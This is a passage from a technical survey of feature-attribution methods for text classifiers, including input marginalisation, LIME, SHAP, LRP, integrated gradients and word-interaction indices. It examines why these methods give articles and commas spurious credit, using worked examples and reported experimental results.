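$$\phi_i = \text{logodds}\, f(x) - \text{logodds} \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w}), \qquad \text{logodds}\, q = \log_2 \frac{q}{1-q}$$

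Here $p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that BERT gives word $w$ in the gap, and $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with $w$ in that position. In the comma example, "not" would lower the probability of a positive label to 0.457, but BERT gives it a low probability there, so it barely affects the average. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them.

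This looks like a solution to over-attribution, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, identified a flaw. The average includes the original word. If BERT predicts that word with probability $p$, the difference between the original output and the average is

$$f(x) - \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \to w}) = (1-p)\,\big[f(x) - \bar f_{\text{other}}\big]$$

where $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is the average output for all the other words. BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 in "a good stepping stone". Suppose a model's output were 0.9 with "stepping" and 0.1 with any other word. The difference would be only 0.017, although the choice of word changes the output by 0.8. Taking log odds loosens this limit when the model is nearly certain of its answer, but it doesn't remove the dependence on $p$.

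Pham and colleagues checked this by randomizing the weights of a classifier's final layer three times. In "hot air balloons", all three words kept scores near zero each time. Words this predictable are common, as BERT correctly guessed the missing word 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

Filler words are often easy to guess too. In the same film review, BERT gives a probability of 0.87 to "for" after "stepping stone". Input marginalisation will therefore tend to give filler words low scores even if the model relies on them, so the low average for neutral words isn't good evidence of faithfulness. Pham and colleagues also found that the method gives smaller scores overall, which makes 0.053 and 0.175 hard to compare.

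Kim and colleagues tested their method, input marginalisation, by replacing the top-scored words with BERT's suggestions, and it did best. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, but when they deleted the words instead, input marginalisation came last of four methods and leave-one-out by deletion came first. They then removed 10% of the words from the film-review data and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 74.6% when they removed the words with the highest leave-one-out scores, 76.2% when they used input marginalisation scores and 89.2% when they removed words at random. With 20% or 30% of the words removed, the two methods did not differ significantly.

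Natural replacements help so little partly because removing one word does little damage. On three datasets, deleting a single token lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, while LIME's deletions, which remove about half the words on average, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT's suggestions improved its results slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, though its explanations came no closer to human highlights.

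Accuracy is a coarse measure of damage, though, because it falls only when the label changes. Padding over the comma lowered the probability by 0.089 without changing the label. A distortion of that size would barely affect the score for "great", but it could account for almost all of a comma's score. Replacement models can also bias Shapley values, and some methods try to correct this by reweighting.

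### Choosing what to compare with

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four common starting points for integrated gradients on text: all-zero embeddings, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models, though it can work when every point on the path resembles real input.

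Another option is to start from real text. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) does this with a classifier built on SmolLM3-3B, an open-weight model from Hugging Face. The classifier can assign probability to a group of answers, such as "B or C", without dividing it between them. The paper explains the classifier's uncertainty about an answer, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the answer could have.

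One synthetic question about fictional medical conditions included a test result, 8 of the 205 tokens, that distinguished between two plausible answers. The researchers measured the test result's share of the total absolute score for two kinds of reference prompt.

| Reference prompt | Clue's share of the total | Rank of its highest-scored token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 questions from the training data | 2.07% | 44 |
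| The same question without the test result | 52.59% | 1 |

The difference follows from the formula, which multiplies each gradient by the gap between the input and the baseline. A token with the same embedding in both prompts gets zero credit. When the baseline is an unrelated question, most positions hold different words, so the instructions and answer options share the credit with the clue. Even "the" can get credit if the baseline question has "patient" in that position. With the training questions as baselines, eight-token stretches outside the clue received an average of 3.40% of the credit, more than the clue did.

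Achara and colleagues warn that the 52.59% measures something different and doesn't show that the method has become better at finding the clue. The reference prompt also had to match the original's length and layout, which changed the output being explained. When the model processed the two prompts normally, adding the test result reduced the uncertainty measure by 0.479, but against the adjusted reference, the measure rose by 0.003. More than half the credit went to the clue, but the scores explained this tiny increase instead of the much larger decrease.

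This is one example, and the synthetic data contained shortcuts, so nobody knows whether the model relied on the clue. But the mechanism is general. An analyst can clear filler words from a heat map by choosing a reference with the same fillers in the same places, but this doesn't show whether the model uses them.

### Scores from too few samples

Most scores are estimates, and their ranking can be stable even when their values are inaccurate. Achara and colleagues repeated their gradient calculations on four synthetic questions with different numbers of samples. With an all-zero baseline, the median rank correlation between calculations was 0.98, but the sum of the scores was typically off by 0.64, on an uncertainty scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to about 0.00001 when they used the adjusted references and evaluated far more points along the path at higher numerical precision.

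In theory, LIME gives little or no credit to words that a simple model does not use. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that LIME's scores approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and worked out those values. If a model only checks whether one word is present, that word gets 1 and every other word gets 0. If it outputs 1 when a review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything", those three words get high scores and the rest get scores near zero. For a linear model based on word frequencies, each score is about 1.36 times the word's contribution, so words with no weight get roughly zero.

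In a short text, a "near zero" score can still be large enough to notice. For example, a model might output 1 only when "not" and "bad" are both present. For the text "the film was not bad", with unlimited samples and a very wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives 0.45 to "not" and "bad" and −0.05 to each of the other words, including "the". The Shapley values would be ½ for "not" and "bad" and 0 for the rest. The error comes from how LIME's text software picks its samples. It first chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones. This produces many more nearly complete and nearly empty texts than if every subset were equally likely, which shifts the linear fit's scores for words that the model ignores. The error shrinks as the text gets longer.

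The software is also more local than the kernel formula with $\sigma^2 = 25$ suggests. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the code multiplies the distance by 100 before comparing it with a kernel width of 25. An empty text then gets 0.03% of the weight of the full one, instead of the 96% given by the formula. For a text of 20 different words, about half of the weight falls on versions missing five words or fewer. The comparison with the Banzhaf value therefore describes this version of the software poorly.

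Several conditions behind the reassuring theory fail in practice:

- **The model.** The proofs cover decision trees and linear models that look only at which words occur and how often. Such models can ignore "the" completely. A transformer also responds to word order and broken grammar, so deleting "the" can change its output even if the article carries no information about the label.
- **The number of samples.** The number needed for the proven guarantee grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. Real results are much better than this bound, and 5,000 samples, the default, matched the theory well on reviews with about 30 distinct words. On long film reviews, however, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that with fewer than 4,000 samples, a slight change in the number produced very different explanations of BERT-type models.
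- **The kernel.** In one example, the score for "came" was negative with a narrow kernel and positive with a wider one. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.
- **The selection of words.** LIME often picks a few words to show, a step that the theory leaves out. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes running LIME 100 times on each of two news posts and recording the three words it selected. For one post, the selected words were consistent and meaningful. For the other, they were uninformative.

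*S-LIME* (2021) explains how feature selection can make sampling noise worse. In 100 runs on one medical record, only three features appeared consistently among the top five. The selection method, which drops features with small effects, made spurious features more likely to fill the other places. The data were tabular, but the same could happen with text. If only two words matter and the display shows five, the other three may be filler words picked by chance.

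SHAP has a similar weakness. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) compared word rankings from runs that differed only in their random seed. With 25 to 200 samples per text, the average rank correlation was 0.16. Rerunning the method with a new seed is a quick check, since a filler word that drops out of the top ranks was probably there by chance. A filler word that stays could still rank high because of the baseline or damaged text, which are the same in every run.

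### Three scores on one small model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived attention, gradient and LIME scores for a classifier with one attention layer, which is simple enough to write out in full. With a single attention head, its output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$ and $c_t$ is what the final layer makes of that word's vector. A positive $c_t$ pushes the output towards a positive label. The three scores are then:

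| Method | Score for word $t$ |
|---|---|
| Attention | $\alpha_t$ |
| Gradient | $\alpha_t \left[u + \frac{c_t - f}{\sqrt{m}}\, w\right]$ |
| LIME, approximately | $\frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t c_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, c_{h,t}\right)$ |

The vectors $u$ and $w$ are the same for every word. Moving a word's embedding along $u$ raises its $c_t$, and moving it along $w$ raises its attention weight. The number $m$ is the size of the vectors used to compute attention, and $h$ marks the unknown-word token that LIME puts in place of a missing word. The gradient is a vector, so software usually reports its length or average.

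Suppose "the" has an attention weight of 0.3 but the final layer cancels its vector, so $c_t = 0$. An attention heat map would still shade "the" heavily. Lopardo and colleagues consider it an advantage of LIME that the word's own term disappears. But the replacement's term remains, so if the unknown-word token pushes the output towards a negative label, "the" gets a positive score merely for not being that token. The gradient is also nonzero, because the output would still respond to a small change in the word's vector.

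Even here, the attention score on "the" reflects a real effect, because weight on "the" leaves less for the other words. If the output is 0.35, deleting "the" and rescaling the other weights would raise it to 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. A word can therefore still influence the result when the final layer cancels its own contribution.

Attention and gradient scores may also agree because both formulas contain the factor $\alpha_t$. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this correlation may not hold in deeper models. Their LIME formula is an approximation for long texts.

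### Passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words. It needs only one backward pass and no altered texts, so it avoids damaged inputs and sampling noise. But the analyst must choose a rule for dividing the score at each step. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found problems with the rules in AttnLRP, a recent version for transformers.

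The first problem arises when the network multiplies two quantities, as attention layers constantly do. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the credit. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24, and the scores depend on the order of multiplication:

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
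| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The order of the calculation doesn't change what the function does, so the first two rows differ only because of how the calculation is written. You et al. confirmed the effect in two small image networks that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for both.

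The second problem could affect filler words more directly. The softmax step in attention always produces weights that add up to one, even when nothing in the text stands out. If the weights are uniform by default, AttnLRP still spreads credit evenly over the words, even though removing any of them might change nothing. CP-LRP, an older version, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes no credit through them.

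With BERT on short film reviews, CP-LRP's scores had an average correlation with leave-one-out of 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP's. Most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. On long reviews, the two versions were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports that LRP explanations varied slightly more between training runs when the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence. They suspect that the scores reflected small relations between words that should have been zero.

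The dependence on calculation order is a clear defect, because two identical functions should have the same explanation. The correlations are weaker evidence because You et al. use leave-one-out as the reference. Leave-one-out gives zero credit to words that duplicate each other, so a method that credits both copies would correlate poorly with it without being wrong. When they removed words from the short reviews in order of importance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better than CP-LRP (0.83 versus 0.79), and leave-one-out scored 0.78. They also didn't measure how much credit went to filler words, so the softmax explanation for high-scoring articles and commas remains a hypothesis.

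## Do explanations that score word groups avoid the problem?

A method that scores only single words has to assign joint effects to those words, which is how "the" got a Shapley value of −0.05 in the invented model with "not", "bad" and "the". An interaction explanation also scores pairs or groups of words, so "the" could get zero while "the bad" gets the joint effect of the two words. Whether this happens depends on how the method separates a word's own effect from the group's.

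### Moving credit from words to pairs

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, extend the Shapley value to groups up to a chosen size. If pairs are the largest groups, the scores in terms of the effects $m$ are

$$I_i = m(\{i\}) \qquad\qquad I_{ij} = \sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} \frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

A word's score is its effect when shown alone. A pair's score is the interaction between its two words, plus an equal share of every larger interaction that includes both.

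| | not | bad | the | not + bad | the + bad | not + the | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.05 | – | – | – | 0.4 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"The" now scores zero, but two pairs that include it have nonzero scores. For any model, splitting each pair's score equally between its words gives back the Shapley values. The index therefore shows which pairs the credit for "the" came from, but it doesn't remove any of that credit.

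A filler word had a much larger role in a real model. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the index to a small convolutional network that classified film reviews. In "A crisp psychological drama (and) a fascinating little thriller", the opening "A" had almost no effect alone, but its interaction with "crisp" made up 0.48 of the total change in output. They suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the start of a review, and that "A" marks the start. They removed words by setting their embeddings to zero, so replacing "A" with "One" would be a useful check. They also used integrated gradients to pick influential words and computed interactions only among those, so "A" must have ranked high as a single word too.

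Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, take a different route to pair scores. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to explain a feature's score in terms of the other features:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

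This is the score for a pair of different features. A feature's main effect is its integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with the other features, $\Gamma_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Gamma_{ij}$.

Subtracting a feature's interactions from its integrated-gradients score, as Integrated Hessians does, doesn't remove all the credit that comes from interactions. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature has an integrated-gradients score of ½ and the interaction $\Gamma_{12}$ is ¼. That leaves each feature with a main effect of ¼, although neither changes the output alone. The Shapley–Taylor index would give each feature 0 and the pair 1. With Integrated Hessians, a filler word that affects the output only through its neighbours can therefore still receive a main effect.

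Pair scores can still reveal differences between models. For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT predicted a positive label with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network predicted a negative label with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions, such as "movie" with "bad", were negative. The second explanation looks odd because the convolutional network had not learned the negation.

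### Scoring a group by itself

An interaction score is easy to mistake for a group's contribution. "Bad" and "awful" both lower a review's rating, but together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects, so their interaction is positive. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, consider this uninterpretable. Their method, Archipelago, scores the whole group $G$ against a baseline $x'$:

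$$\phi(G) = f\big(x_G,\; x'_{\setminus G}\big) - f(x')$$

The words in $G$ keep their real values, and baseline tokens replace the rest. To find the groups, Archipelago measures how strongly each pair of words interacts, both in the full text and against the baseline. It keeps the strongest pairs and merges any that share a word.

In the invented model, "not" and "bad" have by far the strongest interaction. Keeping only that pair gives "not bad" a score of 0.4 and "the" a score of 0. Both remaining pairs combine "the" with one of those words, so keeping one more pair adds "the" to the group and gives the whole text a single score of 0.4. Whether the filler word looks important therefore depends on how many pairs the analyst keeps. Tsang and colleagues kept three pairs for the sentences they displayed.

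One test used BERT with film reviews and compared each method's highest and lowest 10% of scores with human ratings of phrases. The correlation was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.737 for integrated gradients, 0.286 for the Shapley–Taylor index and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. The correlation measures plausibility. It also penalises correct interaction scores, because a correct positive interaction between "bad" and "awful" disagrees with the phrase's negative rating.

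Archipelago surrounds the group with blanks. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, surround it with many different sets of plausible words, to measure what they call context-independent importance:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\Big[s\big(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta\big) - s\big(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the phrase, $s$ is the model's output, $x_{-\delta}$ is the sentence without the words next to the phrase, and $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a set of replacements for those words. In the simpler of the two algorithms, a language model trained on the task's texts generates the replacements. The algorithm then replaces the phrase with padding tokens and records how much the output falls. The result is a leave-one-out score averaged over 20 sets of replacements, each changing ten neighbouring words.

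Averaging should give little credit to an article, such as "the", that matters only beside one particular word, because that word is usually missing. But the score then reflects how the model treats the article in general, which may differ from its role in the sentence being explained. Averaging also can't remove the padding token's effect if the model reacts to it the same way every time.

On BERT with short film reviews, this algorithm's word scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the weights of a separate linear model whose only input is which words occur. The correlation for ordinary leave-one-out was 0.22. This improvement may not mean that the algorithm scores filler words more faithfully, because the linear model probably gives them weights near zero, and a method can raise its correlation by giving them low scores whether or not BERT uses them.

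### Does the direction of an interaction help?

In "not funny", one might say that "not" changes "funny" more than "funny" changes "not". Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, try to capture this by scoring how much word $i$ contributes because word $j$ is present:

$$\phi_j(i) = \sum_{j \in S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(n-1-|S|)!\,|S|!}{n!}\Big(\big[v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big] - \big[v(S \setminus j \cup i) - v(S \setminus j)\big]\Big)$$

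The first bracket is the effect of adding $i$ when $j$ is present, and the second is the effect when $j$ is missing. For two single words, swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves the formula's four terms and their weights unchanged, so $\phi_j(i)$ always equals $\phi_i(j)$ and the formula can't produce a direction. But the published scores do differ by direction, so the differences must come from estimating each score with 500 random samples or from code that departs from the formula.

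Filler words can also get high scores this way. For example, BERT labelled "you might not buy the ideas" as negative. Of the words scored in the presence of "not", "the" had the highest score at 0.103, ahead of "buy" at 0.081 and "might" at 0.015.

Lu and colleagues report better results than earlier interaction methods on removal tests. Deleting the top 20% of words lowered BERT's confidence on short film reviews by up to 0.19, compared with 0.11 for Archipelago, the best of the earlier methods. To run the test, they had to convert the pair scores into a ranking of single words using PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. The result therefore reflects the word ranking and doesn't show that the pair scores were right.

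### A test with known grammar rules

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested interaction methods on models whose rules they knew. They generated strings from a formal grammar, corrupted some by changing one symbol, and trained small recurrent networks to tell the corrupted strings from the intact ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy on new strings, which would be very hard without learning the rule.

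In the first language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, and the rest is random. In the second, two types of brackets must open and close correctly. For each symbol that belongs to a rule, the researchers checked how high its true partner ranked among all the symbols it could interact with. A score of 1 means the partner always came first, and random rankings give about 0.5.

| Method | Matching symbols: zeros | Matching symbols: valid strings | Matching symbols: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: samples that fit the rest |
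|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

The column headings give the baseline. The Shapley interaction index, whose scores need not add up to the output, is an older relative of the Shapley–Taylor index.

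The baseline often mattered more than the method. With a baseline of zeros, no method recovered either rule reliably. For the matching symbols, every method got a perfect score with at least one baseline drawn from real strings, but Integrated Hessians did so only with valid strings and Archipelago only with corrupted ones. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that these two methods consistently fail is true only for the brackets. The best baseline for the brackets swapped each one for the other type, which kept the structure while changing every symbol, but this swap has no obvious equivalent in ordinary sentences.

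The matching-symbols language is also the closest this literature comes to a test of filler words, because every symbol after the second is irrelevant. With zeros as the baseline, all five methods sometimes ranked an irrelevant symbol above the true partner. A perfect score means a method never did this, but irrelevant symbols could still have received much of the credit because the test uses only ranks.

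The findings about baselines didn't hold for real language. Jumelet and Zuidema fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, then checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on in a standard grammatical analysis. This time a baseline of zeros gave some of the best results, including 0.74 for the Shapley–Taylor index. Removing both words worked best with padding tokens (0.76) and was no better than chance with randomly sampled words. Nobody knows whether RoBERTa follows those grammatical links, so a low score could come from either the model or the method.

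### Words, word pairs and pairs of spans

Tasks that compare two texts offer the strongest case for scoring groups. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives a fact-checking example in which highlighting "Rodney" doesn't show that the model matched the name in the claim with the same name in the evidence. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared three kinds of explanation on such tasks:

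- **Words.** Each token gets a score, from Shapley values, attention or integrated gradients.
- **Word pairs.** Each pair joins a token from one text with a token from the other, and its score comes from a two-word version of one of these methods.
- **Span pairs.** An algorithm for finding clusters in networks groups strongly linked tokens into stretches of neighbouring words, and a pair of stretches gets the average score of the word pairs inside it.

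Sun and colleagues used BERT and BART, a model that can also generate text, on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They tested three scoring methods with each model and dataset, for a total of twelve comparisons. A span pair contains more words than a single word, so they matched the number of distinct tokens removed or kept. They replaced removed tokens with mask tokens and counted how often the label changed.

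| Test | Words | Word pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comprehensiveness | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Best sufficiency | 3 of 12 | – | 7 of 12 |
| Most help in predicting the model's answers | – | – | 9 of 12 |

The dashes mark counts that the paper's text doesn't give. For the last row, the researchers trained a second model to imitate the first, with explanations added to its input. Span pairs raised the second model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points compared with no explanation.

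Span pairs never had the best comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the tokens that spans include to form a readable phrase, even though they don't contribute to the prediction. When the number of removed tokens is fixed, each of these tokens takes a place that a more influential one could have had. Grouping words into spans can therefore add filler words to an explanation.

The better sufficiency of span pairs is harder to interpret. Keeping whole phrases leaves more natural text than keeping scattered words, which could help a model whether or not the phrases are the important ones. The study's random baselines help check this because they include randomly chosen span pairs. On FEVER, neither word pairs nor span pairs consistently beat their random baselines, while word explanations did. Some of the advantage of span pairs may therefore come from keeping phrases whole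 rather than from choosing the important ones. The study's formula for sufficiency also probably has its two cases reversed. It gives a high value when the label survives, but the charts mark low values as better, and the appendix agrees with the charts because it describes averaging the label changes.

Word groups also matched human highlights better than single words did, but sometimes only slightly. With BERT and attention scores on SNLI, agreement on individual tokens was 79.6% for word pairs, 78.3% for span pairs and 77.6% for single words, while the random baselines reached 75% to 77%.

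Sun and colleagues mention that the explanations sometimes emphasised prepositions, and that they couldn't tell whether the model or the method was responsible. They didn't measure how much credit the explanations gave to filler words.

### Finding a few interactions in a long text

A text of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and more than four million groups of three, too many to test one by one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing them all by assuming that only a few groups matter much. In their example, "Her acting never fails to impress", word scores give positive credit to "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX reports the double negative as a unit.

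SPEX uses a Fourier transform, which writes the model's output for any subset $S$ of the words as a sum with one coefficient per group:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

It finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. It runs the model on carefully chosen sets of masked texts. Combining the outputs gives sums of coefficients, and if few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
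2. It changes the masks in a fixed pattern. This flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words are in its group. The sequence of flips works like a coded message, and a standard error-correcting decoder turns it into the list of words.
3. It uses the coefficients it has found to untangle sums that contained more than one, and repeats until nothing changes.

The result is a short formula that predicts the model's output for any masked version of the text. Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of variation that this formula $\hat f$ explains:

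$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. They estimate it from 10,000 random masks per text. SPEX handled inputs with about 1,000 units and improved on single-word methods by up to 20%. It needs roughly 20,000 model calls for an input of 100 units, which is expensive for a large model.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using the fact that important groups tend to contain smaller important groups. In the paper's samples, when a group had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one of its members. Decision trees are good at learning this structure, so ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, trains a collection of small trees to imitate its outputs, and reads the Fourier coefficients from the trees.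 About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' full accuracy.

It was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, and 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model of single words. But it ran only about three times faster than SPEX with DistilBERT and five times faster with an image-and-text model. The method still requires a lot of computation. The experiments used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ units, which is about 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review.

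A 2026 appraisal, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, credits this line of work with the tenfold saving but questions the evidence that its interactions are meaningful. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX's groups with sentences that people had marked as relevant in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several documents. People marked the relevant sentences without grouping them, so a match shows that SPEX found relevant material, not that it grouped the material correctly. The test also used whole sentences as units, so it provides no evidence about articles or commas.

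### Fewer filler words or better predictions?

$R^2$ measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are missing, usually about half of the text. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP's $R^2$ was below zero, which means that always guessing the average output would have been more accurate. Shapley values aren't designed to predict outputs for half-masked texts, so the low score doesn't show that SHAP gave more credit to filler words.

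The invented model shows what a sparse explanation does to a filler word. Its eight Fourier coefficients are:

| Group | Coefficient | Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | −0.0875 | not, bad | 0.2875 |
| not | −0.2875 | the, bad | −0.0375 |
| bad | 0.0875 | not, the | 0.0375 |
| the | 0.0375 | not, bad, the | −0.0375 |

The word "the" has a nonzero Fourier coefficient even though it has no effect alone. A single word's Fourier coefficient is minus half its Banzhaf value, so it includes a share of the word's interactions. Unlike the Shapley–Taylor index, the Fourier basis doesn't separate single-word effects from interactions.

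Keeping only the four largest coefficients removes "the" from the explanation completely. The shorter formula still has an $R^2$ of 0.97 and gives exactly the right output, 0.4, for the full text, but it predicts −0.75 instead of −0.9 for the fragment "the bad". Sparsity can therefore clear filler words from a display, but it removes them because their coefficients are small, whether those come from noise or from a weak effect that the model really has. If the model reacted strongly to a masked comma, the comma would stay in the explanation.

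Listing every pair has the opposite effect. If 5 of a text's 20 words are fillers, they make up 25% of the words but appear in 85 of the 190 pairs, or 45%. A fair comparison with single-word scores would therefore have to count the credit given to each filler word and to every group containing one. None of these studies reports that figure. A dataset whose articles vary at random, like the second one in the dry run, would be a good place to measure it, because both amounts should be close to zero.

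## Does combining or reweighting scores reduce the errors?

Instead of scoring groups, an analyst could keep one score per word and try to repair it by combining it with another. The word-alone score leaves out all of a word's interactions and leave-one-out counts them in full, so a mixture might keep the effect of "not" on "bad" and drop the credit for "the". In the invented three-word model, a plain average appears to work:

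| Score | not | bad | the | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Product of the two | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.4 |

The average gives "the" a score of zero, compared with its Shapley value of −0.05, and "not" keeps a large positive score. However, the scores now add up to 0.55, while the model's output is 0.4. Multiplying the two scores is stricter because a word then needs an effect both alone and in the full text, which removes "not" as well as "the".

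### Why "the" dropped out

The average for "the" is zero only because both scores being averaged are zero. The leave-one-out score for "the" is zero because the word's interaction with "bad" and the three-word interaction cancel.

Without the three-word interaction, the output for the full text is 0.1 and leave-one-out gives "the" a score of −0.3. The average scores are then 0.5 for "not", −0.25 for "bad" and −0.15 for "the". These are the Shapley values of the changed model, so averaging has removed none of the credit for "the".

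The same thing happens in any model whose words interact only in pairs:

$$\text{LOO}_i = m(\{i\}) + \sum_{j \neq i} m(\{i,j\})$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{alone}_i + \text{LOO}_i\big) = m(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} m(\{i,j\}) = \text{Shapley}_i$$

The average and the Shapley value differ only when three or more words interact. The Shapley value gives each word in a three-word interaction a third of it. The average gives each word half, however many words share the interaction, so it counts a three-word interaction one and a half times. In Jiang's experiment with the three sentences of a worked example, the averages would add up to 1.28, although the sentences together raised accuracy by 1.00.

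Changing the proportions doesn't help either. Suppose the word-alone score gets weight $\lambda$ and the leave-one-out score gets $1-\lambda$. Neither "not" nor "the" has any effect alone, so each word's combined score is $1-\lambda$ times its leave-one-out score. Every choice of $\lambda$ scales both words' leave-one-out scores by the same factor, so the mixture can't separate a negation from an article that interacts with its neighbour.

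Averaging fixes the zeros that leave-one-out gives to duplicated words. In the "either feature" model, the average gives each feature ½. If every article in a beer review signals the label, the average would correctly raise the articles' scores.

A test of such mixtures needs texts in which words interact, because a mixture has little to correct when spotting "wonderful" and "awful" is enough to classify a review. To check whether their film reviews were too simple for interaction-aware scores to do better than simpler ones, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared their classifier with one that only registers which words occur.

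### Weighting contributions by group size

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, propose a more general mixture. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the average change in the output when word $i$ joins $j-1$ other words. The score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\, \Delta_j(i), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

$\Delta_1$ is the word-alone score, $\Delta_d$ is leave-one-out, and equal weights give the Shapley value. The invented model has three such contributions per word:

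| Word added | not | bad | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Last | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

All the credit for "the" comes from the second row, where one other word is present. Averaging the word-alone and leave-one-out scores gives the three rows weights of ½, 0 and ½, so it leaves out the second row.

Kwon and Zou don't fix the weights in advance. Their method tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that does best on a measure the user chooses. In the experiments, it chose among 13 sets, including word-alone, leave-one-out and Shapley weights, and the measure was the area under the prediction recovery error curve:

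$$\text{AUP} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \Big| f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_{\text{top }k} = x_{\text{top }k}\big] \Big|$$

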